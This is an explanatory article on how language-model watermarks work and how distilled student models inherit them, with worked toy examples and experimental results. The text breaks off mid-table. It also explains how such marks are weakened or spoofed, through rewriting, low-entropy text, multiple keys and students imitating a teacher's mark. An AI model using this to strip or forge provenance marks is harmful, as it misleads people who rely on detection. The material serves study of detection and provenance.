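# Radioactive watermarks and model fingerprints: how students inherit statistical traces from generated text

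## Teachers, students and traces in generated text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train these models on large collections of human writing and, increasingly, on text from other models. Training one model on the output of another is called *distillation*. The model that produces the text is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that generated 800,000 samples with its flagship model R1 and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models kept much of R1's reasoning ability while using a fraction of the computation. Distillation can also happen by accident. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crowd workers who use ChatGPT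 to do their writing tasks, so that a dataset bought as human work is partly written by a model.

Generated text carries statistical patterns that have little to do with its meaning. A teacher's owner can deliberately add a *watermark*, a slight bias in word choice that anyone with the secret key can detect. Every model also has a *fingerprint*, made up of unplanned patterns in wording, format and content. A student trained on the text can absorb either kind of trace, and researchers look for these traces in suspect models to find out whose text they were trained on. This inheritance is also relevant to a wider worry that hidden traits might pass between models through harmless-looking text.

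### From scores to words

Language models work with *tokens*, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed, and Barolo puts its usual size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position in a text the model computes one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives each token a positive weight, and then divides each weight by the sum of all of them:

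p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and p_i its probability. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens, which has to continue the words "The results were".

| Token | Logit | Weight | Probability | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| clear | 1.79 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| mixed | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
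| striking | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

The last column shows how *sampling* works. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes it as a lookup in which the program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains that number. A draw of 0.62 yields "clear". The program then appends that token to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and draws again.

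Because the weights are exponentials, adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its weight by a fixed factor. Adding 0.69 to the logit of "mixed" doubles its weight from 3 to 6 and raises its probability from 0.15 to 6/23, about 0.26. Some watermarks rely on this operation.

Operators usually reshape the distribution before they sample from it. One way is to divide all the logits by a number called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, so the most likely token is chosen more often. Another way is *top-p* sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, then rescales them. With p at 0.9, "striking" can never appear. These settings matter for distillation because the student is trained only on the text they help produce.

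### Training on probabilities and training on text

Most students are already working models before distillation, which adjusts them further through *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning changes the student's parameters to lower its average *cross-entropy* loss over the training text. For a single token, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that token. If the text reads "mixed" and the student gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11.

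A student with access to the teacher's full probabilities has more information to learn from. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match all of a large network's output probabilities, including the tiny ones for wrong answers. In their example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio holds information about how the classifier generalises. In one experiment, they distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits using no images of the digit 3, so the student could learn what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. After they corrected a single number that set the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

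Outsiders rarely get such probabilities from commercial language models. *SODA*, a 2026 paper on distillation, treats text-only access as the norm when distilling from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The standard method is plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The student then learns from one token at each position, with no information about the alternatives.

On average, text sampled from the teacher trains the student in the same direction as the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose the student begins with a probability of 0.25 on each of the four toy tokens. With a cross-entropy loss, each training step pushes every logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current one. Given the teacher's full probabilities, the pushes are +0.25 for "good", +0.05 for "clear", −0.10 for "mixed" and −0.20 for "striking". Given a single text that reads "good", they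 are +0.75 for "good" and −0.25 for each of the others, which is a much cruder signal. But the teacher writes "good" half the time, "clear" three times in ten, and so on, so the pushes averaged over many sampled texts are again +0.25, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, note the general result that the average loss on text sampled from the teacher equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution over texts. Both losses are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

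Sampled text therefore gives the student the same target, with noise. In 100 samples "striking" should turn up 5 times, give or take 2. In 10,000 samples it should turn up 500 times, give or take 22, which is precise enough to reveal a small bias in the teacher's choices. A token with a probability of one in a million will usually be absent even from a sample that large, so its probability can't be estimated from the counts. Real contexts are also far more varied than the toy one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens. Long contexts almost never recur, so the student can recover the teacher's probabilities only to the extent that it treats similar contexts alike.

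The equality also holds only when the text is sampled according to the teacher's own probabilities. In their work on machine translation, Kim and Rush instead searched for the teacher's highest-scoring translation of each sentence and trained the student on the best one found. In the toy case, such a student would see "good" every time and could not learn that the teacher gave "mixed" three times the probability of "striking".

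### Reading a test result

Anyone who claims to have found a teacher's trace in a student has to rule out chance, usually with a hypothesis test. The tester tries to reject a *null hypothesis*, which here is that the suspect model did not train on the teacher's text. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose the toy teacher writes "mixed" after "The results were" 15 percent of the time, and models with no connection to it do so 5 percent of the time. A tester collects 100 completions from a suspect model and finds "mixed" in 12 of them. If the suspect's true rate were 5 percent, the probability of a count of 12 or more would be about 0.004, which is the p-value. This differs from the probability that the suspect has no connection to the teacher, which also depends on how common distillation is among the models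 under test.

A tester who needs a yes-or-no answer sets a threshold, which determines two rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-distilled models that the test flags, and the *true positive rate* is the share of distilled models that it flags. Flagging every model with 12 or more cases of "mixed" gives a false positive rate of 0.4 percent and catches 84 percent of the students that inherited the teacher's 15 percent rate exactly. Raising the threshold to 16 lowers the false positive rate to below 0.005 percent, but the test then misses more than half of those students. More data makes the two groups easier to separate. In 1,000 completions, a non-distilled model produces about 50 cases of "mixed" and a student with the teacher's rate produces about 150, so the two groups hardly overlap.

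The 5 percent figure is the weak point in the example. An innocent model might also favour "mixed", perhaps because its developers trained it on many scientific abstracts, and that would make the p-value meaningless. A reliable test needs a trace whose frequency in innocent models the tester can calculate in advance.

### Radioactive images

Researchers at Facebook AI Research and the French institute Inria met that need for image classifiers before anyone did so for text. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, asked whether the owner of an image collection could prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They called their marked images radioactive by analogy with the tracers that doctors use to follow a process inside the body. (The example in Facebook AI's *Using ‘radioactive data’ to detect if a dataset was used for training*, barium sulphate, is in fact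 a contrast agent for X-rays and not radioactive.)

The image classifiers they studied have two parts. The first turns an image into a long list of numbers, called its *features*, which define a point in a space of many dimensions. The second holds one direction in that space for each class, such as "dog" or "bridge", and assigns the image to the class whose direction best fits its features. The method has three stages.

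1. **Marking.** The owner draws a random secret direction in feature space for each class. Using an existing network as a guide, the owner then alters the pixels of some images in the class so that their features shift slightly along the secret direction. The labels stay correct, and the eye cannot see the change.
2. **Training.** Somebody else trains a classifier on a dataset that includes the marked images, by ordinary methods. Training builds each class direction largely out of the features of that class's images, so a little of the secret direction gets mixed in.
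3. **Detection.** The owner measures the cosine similarity between each class direction in the suspect model and the secret direction for that class. It is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The owner converts each value into a p-value and combines the p-values of all the classes into one.

The third stage is a valid statistical test because the owner drew the directions at random. A model that was never trained on the marked images has no relation to those directions, whatever its other properties. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one follows a known distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 512 dimensions, a typical chance value is about 0.04 above or below zero, so a consistent lean towards the secret directions across a thousand classes is hard to attribute to chance. A network trained from scratch arranges its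 feature space in its own way, so the owner first uses unmarked images to fit a linear map between the suspect's feature space and that of the marking network.

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They marked some of the images using a network design called ResNet-18, then trained several designs from scratch on the partly marked data. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so −3 means a p-value of one in a thousand.

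| Share of images marked | ResNet-18 | VGG-16, a different design | Network distilled from the marked ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.85 | −2.14 | −1.58 |
| 2% | −12.63 | −4.49 | −3.07 |
| 5% | −48.8 | −13.01 | −13.60 |
| 10% | below −150 | −33.28 | −34.22 |

Marking 1 percent of the images was enough to give a p-value of about 1 in 70,000 with ResNet-18, and the classifier lost only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Two public models that were not trained on marked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, which are not significant, as expected. However, the 1 percent result depends on the training setup and the architecture. The ResNet-18 model was trained on randomly cropped images, which is standard practice. With fixed central crops, the same share of marked data did not give a significant result, and VGG-16 gave a weaker p-value of about 0.007. When at least 5 percent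 of the images were marked, detection was beyond doubt in every setting reported.

The last column is the most relevant to language models. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the marked network's full output probabilities and found the secret directions in the second network too, so the mark had passed from the data to the teacher and then to the student. Because the student learned from complete probabilities, the experiment does not show whether samples alone would have carried the mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues also concede that the method assumes whoever trains the model is not looking for marks, since an analysis of the feature space could reveal the secret directions.

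### Planted marks and unplanted habits

An ordinary image watermark mostly vanishes in training. In the published version of their paper, Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each image its own watermark and obtained a p-value of 0.001 only when every image in the training set carried one. They explain that training discards whatever does not help to predict the label. The radioactive mark survives because all images of a class share it, which makes it useful for predicting the label. Marks survive more easily in text because the next token is itself the label, so a bias in the teacher's choice of tokens is part of what the student has to predict, even if it is unrelated to the subject. Sander and colleagues extended the term *radioactivity* to language models, defining training data as radioactive if it leaves a statistically detectable trace in a model trained on it.

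The argument applies to a teacher's accidental biases as well as to deliberate ones, but accidental biases are weaker proof. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, recounts that papermakers in thirteenth-century Italy shaped wire in their moulds to leave a mark in the sheet, and soon used the mark to tell their paper from a rival's. A digital watermark serves the same purpose, and because its pattern comes from a secret key, the owner can calculate how often a model not trained on the marked text would match it by chance. A model's habits are not chosen at random, and another model may share them because of similar training data or similar taste among its developers. The tester therefore has to estimate the rate of chance matches by looking at other models. Sablayrolles and colleagues made the same objection to unplanted biases in image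 collections, which they considered too weak to count as evidence because different collections can have the same statistics. However, habits are present even in text that a teacher wrote before anyone thought of marking it.

A trace reaches the student only through the tokens that the teacher sampled, whether or not the trace was planted. Both lines of research therefore examine what a student learns from sampled text besides its content.

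## How a watermark is written into generated text

A text watermark is added at the sampling step. The model computes its probabilities as usual, but the operator's software changes how the next token is drawn from them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a source of pseudo-random numbers, a rule that uses those numbers to choose a token, and a score that measures how well a finished text fits the numbers.

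The numbers come from a *hash function*, which turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The input is the secret watermark key together with the *window*, the k tokens just before the next one. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers from the windows in the finished text, without the model or the prompt. The choices look random to anyone without the key.

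### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that hashes the previous token at each position (so k = 1) and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a *green list* and a *red list*. The simplest version never writes a red token. If the lists are equal in size, a writer who knows nothing about them has a 1 in 2^T chance of producing T tokens without a red one, so 16 tokens are enough to detect the mark. However, the ban damages predictable phrases. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and half of all keys would forbid it.

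The softer version adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token and then samples as normal. When the toy model continues "The results were", the green tokens might be "clear" and "striking", with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, so the green share starts at 0.35. A bonus of 2 multiplies their weights by e², about 7.39, which raises "clear" from 6 to 44.3 and "striking" from 1 to 7.4. The red tokens "good" and "mixed" keep their weights of 10 and 3, so the green share rises to 51.7 out of 64.7, or about 0.80. The model still writes "good" 15 percent of the time, down from 50 percent.

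To score a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the green list's share of the vocabulary. Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones and γ is one half. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Sander and colleagues take the p-value from the binomial distribution, which for 130 or more green tokens out of 200 gives about 1 in 75,000.

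Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using an equal split and a bonus of 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, well above the roughly 128 needed to reach a threshold of z = 4. Detection at that threshold caught 98.4 percent of the texts, at a theoretical false positive rate of 0.003 percent.

That false positive rate holds only if each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of repeated phrases. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that says "Barack Obama" thirty times contains thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector count each combination of window and token only once.

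### The Gumbel-max scheme

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, worked on a different approach while on leave at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw. He outlined the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 and gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP.

For each token i in the vocabulary, the program hashes the key, the window and the token itself into a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then writes the token for which r_i^(1/p_i) is largest, where p_i is the model's probability for that token. Suppose that after "The results were" the hash gives these values:

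| Token | Probability p | Hash value r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| clear | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| mixed | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| striking | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00004 |

The program writes "mixed". An unlikely token is chosen only if its hash value is very close to 1, and "striking" would have needed a value above 0.965 here.

If the hash values are random, each token is chosen with exactly its own probability, p. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. For a random r, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. When several such events are pending, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so the chance is p.

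The detector cannot compute the probabilities without the prompt, but it can recompute the hash value r of every token in the text. Aaronson's score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over these values. The token "mixed" above contributes ln(10), or 2.3. In unmarked text the hash values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An unmarked text of 200 tokens therefore scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. If every position had the toy model's probabilities, marked tokens would contribute 1.89 on average, and a marked text of the same length would score about 378.

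*MirrorMark* (2026) points out that under this rule, the same prompt and key always produce the same text, so a user who asks for a second answer gets the first one again. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices, but this weakens the watermark.

He also advised making the window as long as the expected amount of editing allows. His prototype hashed five tokens at a time, the candidate and the four before it. Changing one word spoils every window that contains it, so a long window makes the mark easier to erase by editing. With a very short window, the key favours the same words so often that readers might notice. He thought the key should stay secret if the watermark is also meant to guard against forgery, because anyone who held it could plant the mark in text that the model never wrote.

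### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament among candidates sampled from the model.

1. The program hashes the key and the last four tokens into a seed. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a series of values, one for each round of the tournament. Each value is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
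2. The program draws candidates from the model's own distribution, four for a tournament of two rounds or eight for three. The same token can appear several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round advances, and a random draw settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Suppose a two-round tournament draws "good", "clear", "good" and "mixed", in that order, and that the first-round values are 0 for "good" and 1 for "clear" and "mixed". Then "clear" beats the first "good" and "mixed" beats the second. If the second-round values are 0 for "clear" and 1 for "mixed", then "mixed" wins and the program writes it.

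In a single round, if "clear" and "striking" have the value 1, a token with the value 0 can win only when both candidates in the pair have the value 0. This happens with probability 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42, so the favoured share rises from 0.35 to 0.58. That is a smaller increase than the green list's rise to 0.80, but the scheme repeats the process with new values in every round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal 30-round tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every token, so software can instead apply each round directly to the whole list of probabilities, using a formula given in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025).

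The simplest score is the average of all the tokens' values, which is about 0.5 in unmarked text. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds there are 6,000 values, so the average should differ from 0.5 by only about 0.006, and even 0.53 would be strong evidence of a mark. Early rounds leave more evidence than late ones because each round uses up some of the available randomness. A better score therefore gives early rounds more weight. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer watermark, converts such a weighted average into a z-score. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. It estimates the probability that a text carries the mark, which is useful for sorting documents but is not a p-value.

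In tests on Google's open Gemma models and a Mistral model, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel-max in texts of the same length. The advantage was largest at low temperatures, and the two were about equally detectable when the model's choices were more varied.

### What "distortion-free" means

Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament are *distortion-free*, which means that the text follows the model's own distribution when averaged over random keys. Under any single key, the text departs from that distribution. The table shows both facts for the toy model. The green-list and tournament columns use a key that favours "clear" and "striking", and the Gumbel-max column uses the hash values given earlier.

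| Token | Model's own probability | Green list, one key | Gumbel-max, one key | One tournament round, one key | Green list, average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| clear | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| mixed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| striking | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last column averages over all six ways of dividing four tokens into equal halves. Even with this averaging, the green list shifts probability from "good" to less likely tokens, so it distorts the text whatever the key. For the other two schemes, the average over keys equals the model's own probability.

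In the tournament, this is because every set of values has an equally likely mirror image, with the ones and zeros exchanged. When "clear" and "striking" have the value 1, one round raises the probability of "clear" from 0.30 to 0.495. When "good" and "mixed" have the value 1 instead, it falls to 0.105. The average is 0.30, its original probability. The changes cancel in the same way for every token and every pair of mirror images, and therefore for any number of rounds. They do not cancel if more than two candidates compete in each match. Dathathri and colleagues offer this variant to operators who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

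If an operator keeps one key, the watermark's biases don't average out across keys. Readers still don't notice them, because the favoured tokens change with every four-token window, so a word favoured in one sentence can be disfavoured in another. But whenever the same four tokens recur, the watermark favours the same continuations. Someone who collected thousands of responses containing that window could see the bias in the word counts, and a student model trains on such a collection.

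Applying the same push each time a window recurs within a response can also send the model into loops, so SynthID-Text samples normally at every recurrence. This makes whole responses, as well as single tokens, distortion-free on average over keys. The operator can also track windows from earlier responses, which preserves variety across responses but makes the mark harder to detect and requires more computation. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used the single-response version, which leaves the bias across responses in place.

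To check whether users could tell the difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared the ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, which is within chance. This shows that the mark does not bother readers, but the test did not measure whether a program could learn the bias.

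### Why predictable passages carry little signal

All three schemes need a choice between tokens, and in many places the model has almost none. The usual measure of this choice is *entropy*, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread over more tokens.

A watermark leaves little trace in text where the next token is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.99 after "Barack". In the green-list scheme, "Obama" would still have a probability of 0.93 if every token except "Obama" received a bonus of 2. In a tournament, nearly all the candidates would be "Obama", so it would win whatever its values are. Under Gumbel-max, a token written with probability 0.99 adds about 1.007 to the score on average, compared with 1 in unmarked text. Aaronson gives the example of a request for the first 200 prime numbers, where little can be marked except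 perhaps the spacing.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows in proportion to log(1/α)/h², where h is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable probability of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the required length, while lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) proposes a statistically more efficient test for the same scheme, but no test can detect a watermark in text where each next token was already certain.

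In experiments, too, watermarks were harder to detect in low-entropy text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of their texts with the lowest entropy, the detector found the watermark in all the rest. The texts it had missed typically reproduced memorised human passages. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and models trained on human ratings tend to have lower entropy in their next-token predictions. Low temperatures and narrow top-p settings reduce entropy further. A teacher's code or factual answers can therefore carry a much weaker watermark than its essays, even under the same key.

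### Watermarks in commercial models

OpenAI had a working prototype of Gumbel-max in 2022, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough to detect the watermark. The company never deployed it. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that one of OpenAI's worries was that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. Google was the first to mark text at scale, with SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots by October 2024. Google now marks most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age.

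The other large developers followed because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives 2 December as the deadline for older models. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The law firm Freshfields reports that the final code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts shorter text. Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that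 have accepted the rules.

Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of the SynthID-Text approach and acknowledges several limits:

- Detection works poorly on short passages, and a complete rewrite removes the mark.
- Factual passages and code carry less of it, because they leave fewer free choices.
- A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.
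- A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, and the detector cannot recognise other companies' models.

The mark also contains nothing about the user. If it were detected in a student model, it could indicate that the text came from Claude, but not which account collected it.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to several Claude models released before the rule took effect, and it applies worldwide, including through cloud providers. Its detector is in private preview for regulators, researchers, journalists and some other organisations. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably mark their text when a customer changes the temperature or similar sampling settings, which matters for distillation.

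OpenAI began a narrower rollout on 5 October 2026. Its system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. Customers who use OpenAI's programming interface, the usual route for collecting text in bulk, get the watermark only if they ask for it. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and OpenAI is opening its detector to researchers first. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken the mark.

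## Why a student model learns its teacher's watermark

A watermark changes how often particular tokens follow particular windows in the teacher's text, and the student trains on those frequencies. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show that a student trained on text with a sampling-time watermark also writes watermarked text, even with ordinary sampling and without the key. To catch imitators, earlier researchers had planted other marks in a model's answers, such as a preference for certain synonyms.

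### The pull of the training loss

Consider every place in the training text where a context c occurs. The student's average cross-entropy loss at those places is

L(c) = −Σ_i q(i | c) log p(i | c)

where p(i | c) is the probability that the student gives to token i, and q(i | c) is the share of those places where token i comes next. The loss is lowest when p equals q. In text sampled from a teacher, q approaches the average of the distributions that the teacher's software sampled from. If one key marked all the text, that average is the watermarked distribution, and training moves the student's own probabilities towards it.

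The toy teacher's green list favours "clear" and "striking" after "were", and the bonus raises the probability of "clear" from 30 to 68 percent. If the student starts with the teacher's unmarked probabilities, the average pushes on its logits are −0.35 for "good", +0.38 for "clear", −0.10 for "mixed" and +0.06 for "striking". These pushes shrink to zero only when the student also writes "clear" 68 percent of the time.

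The same green list applies after "The roads were" and "Her instructions were". The subject changes the underlying probabilities, but the bonus stays the same. A student can therefore lower its loss in all these contexts by raising the logits of the same tokens whenever the last token is "were".

The student doesn't need the key to learn the watermark. The key and the hash function determine which tokens are green, but the student only has to learn the resulting word frequencies. In effect, it memorises entries from a table it cannot compute, and it has no entry for a window that never occurred in the training text.

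Gumbel-max leaves a similar trace, although it has no list of favoured tokens. With the hash values used earlier (0.40 for "good", 0.70 for "clear", 0.90 for "mixed" and 0.60 for "striking"), the program wrote "mixed", which had a probability of only 0.15. If another sentence ends in the same window but the model's probabilities for these words, in the same order, are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the program writes "good", because its r^(1/p) is 0.27, compared with 0.22 for "mixed". The choice varies with the sentence, but "mixed" follows this window more often than its probabilities predict, and the student learns this higher frequency.

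### Why a fixed key matters

If the operator drew a new key for every text, q would be an average over keys. For Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament, that average is the model's own distribution, so the student would have no watermark to learn. For the green list, q would differ from the model's distribution only by the slight flattening computed earlier, with "good" at 0.44 instead of 0.50. That flattening is the same whichever keys the operator used, so a detector could not find it with any key.

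A student can learn even a distortion-free watermark because it trains on text generated with one key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that such a watermark stays distortion-free across many texts if the random numbers behind it never repeat, but that under existing schemes they eventually must repeat.

Gu and colleagues tested the intermediate case of two keys, each marking half of the training texts. With a single key and a green list at k = 1, the median p-value of the student's texts was 8 × 10⁻⁷. With two keys, it was 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other. This is close to what the averaging argument predicts, since mixing two keys should roughly halve the tilt towards each, and with it the z-score. A p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a z-score of about 4.8, and half of that gives a p-value of about 0.008. The signal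 weakened more for Gumbel-max, where the median p-value rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with one key to 0.003 and 0.004 with two.

The student can distinguish several keys if something in the text shows which one applies. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), a special token at the start of each text indicated the key, and one model learned four keys. The signal weakened as keys were added. With four, the test detected on average half of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

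An operator could make the mark harder to learn by using many keys, but this would weaken detection because the detector would have to try every key and correct its p-values for the number of attempts.

### Counting the windows

A student can usually generalise from one context to similar ones, but this doesn't help it learn a watermark because, as Sander and colleagues point out, the hash function makes the green lists of different windows uncorrelated. Knowing which tokens are green after "were" doesn't help predict which are green after "was". The student has to learn each window's green list separately, from the places where that window occurs.

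The number of possible windows is the vocabulary size raised to the power k. The table uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in the early Llama models, and two sizes of training run. Sander and colleagues trained a student on about 16 million tokens in one experiment, and Gu and colleagues used about 164 million.

| Window size k | Possible windows | Average occurrences of each in 16 million tokens | Average occurrences of each in 164 million tokens |
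|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 512 | 5,120 |
| 2 | about 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 3 | about 3 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | about 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At k = 1, the average window occurs hundreds or thousands of times, often enough for a tilt to stand out from sampling noise. At k = 2, most possible windows never occur.

The averages overstate the difficulty because language is repetitive. A pair of tokens that made up one in a thousand of all pairs would occur 164,000 times in the larger run. A student can therefore learn the tilt after common phrases even when k is 2 or more, but not after rare ones. The student's own text will also contain many windows that were absent from its training data, which dilute the signal. Sander and colleagues found that detection in the student weakens as the window grows, and they give both of these reasons.

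In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) used this patchiness to distinguish a student's writing from its teacher's, given enough text. The teacher's watermark favours green tokens after every window, but a student favours them only where the window and token occurred together in its training text, so its green tokens cluster in common phrases. Students could not reliably imitate the watermark with three-token windows, and the researchers left that setting out of that part of the study.

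When the window is longer than one token, the version of the watermark that Gu and colleagues used adds up the token IDs in the window and hashes the sum. Two IDs below 32,000 have only 63,999 possible sums, so at k = 2 there are at most that many different green lists, each shared by many pairs of tokens. This pattern might have offered students a shortcut, but the poor results at k = 2 suggest that they did not learn it. Token IDs are arbitrary numbers that never appear in the text, so apart from reversed pairs, two windows with the same sum have nothing in common that a student could detect.

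The counting argument also works outside human language. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a green-list watermark at k = 1 in a model that generates DNA sequences from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The student trained on about a million tokens, or about 250 per window. It then generated sequences, 95.5 percent of which scored above z = 2.33, a threshold that 1 percent of unmarked sequences should pass. A control student trained on unmarked output from the same teacher showed no such shift.

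### How well students learn different watermarks

Gu and colleagues compared two ways of training a student. In the first, the student learned to match the watermarked teacher's full probabilities at every position of ordinary web text, so the watermark was present only in the probabilities. In the second, the teacher wrote a 256-token watermarked continuation for each of 640,000 web passages, and the student was fine-tuned on these continuations. Each method processed about 164 million tokens in 5,000 steps.

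The teacher and the student were both Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Because the student began as an exact copy of the unmarked teacher, the watermark was almost the only thing it had to learn. The researchers also ran the sampled-text experiment with Pythia 1.4B as the student, a smaller model that divides text into different tokens.

They tested the green list and Gumbel-max at several window sizes, and a third scheme, KTH, named for its designers' initials. KTH also chooses tokens by the Gumbel-max rule, but its random numbers come from a secret list with one entry for each position in the text, so they don't depend on the preceding words. The list had 256 entries, and each text could start from one of s places in it.

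After training, each student wrote 5,000 news article continuations of 200 tokens each, and the usual detector scored them. The table gives median p-values; the median for unmarked text is 0.5. For KTH, the detector could not report p-values below 0.0001.

| Watermark | Marked teacher | Llama student, full probabilities | Llama student, sampled text | Pythia student, sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
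| Green list, k = 0, bonus 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Green list, k = 1, bonus 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Green list, k = 2, bonus 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
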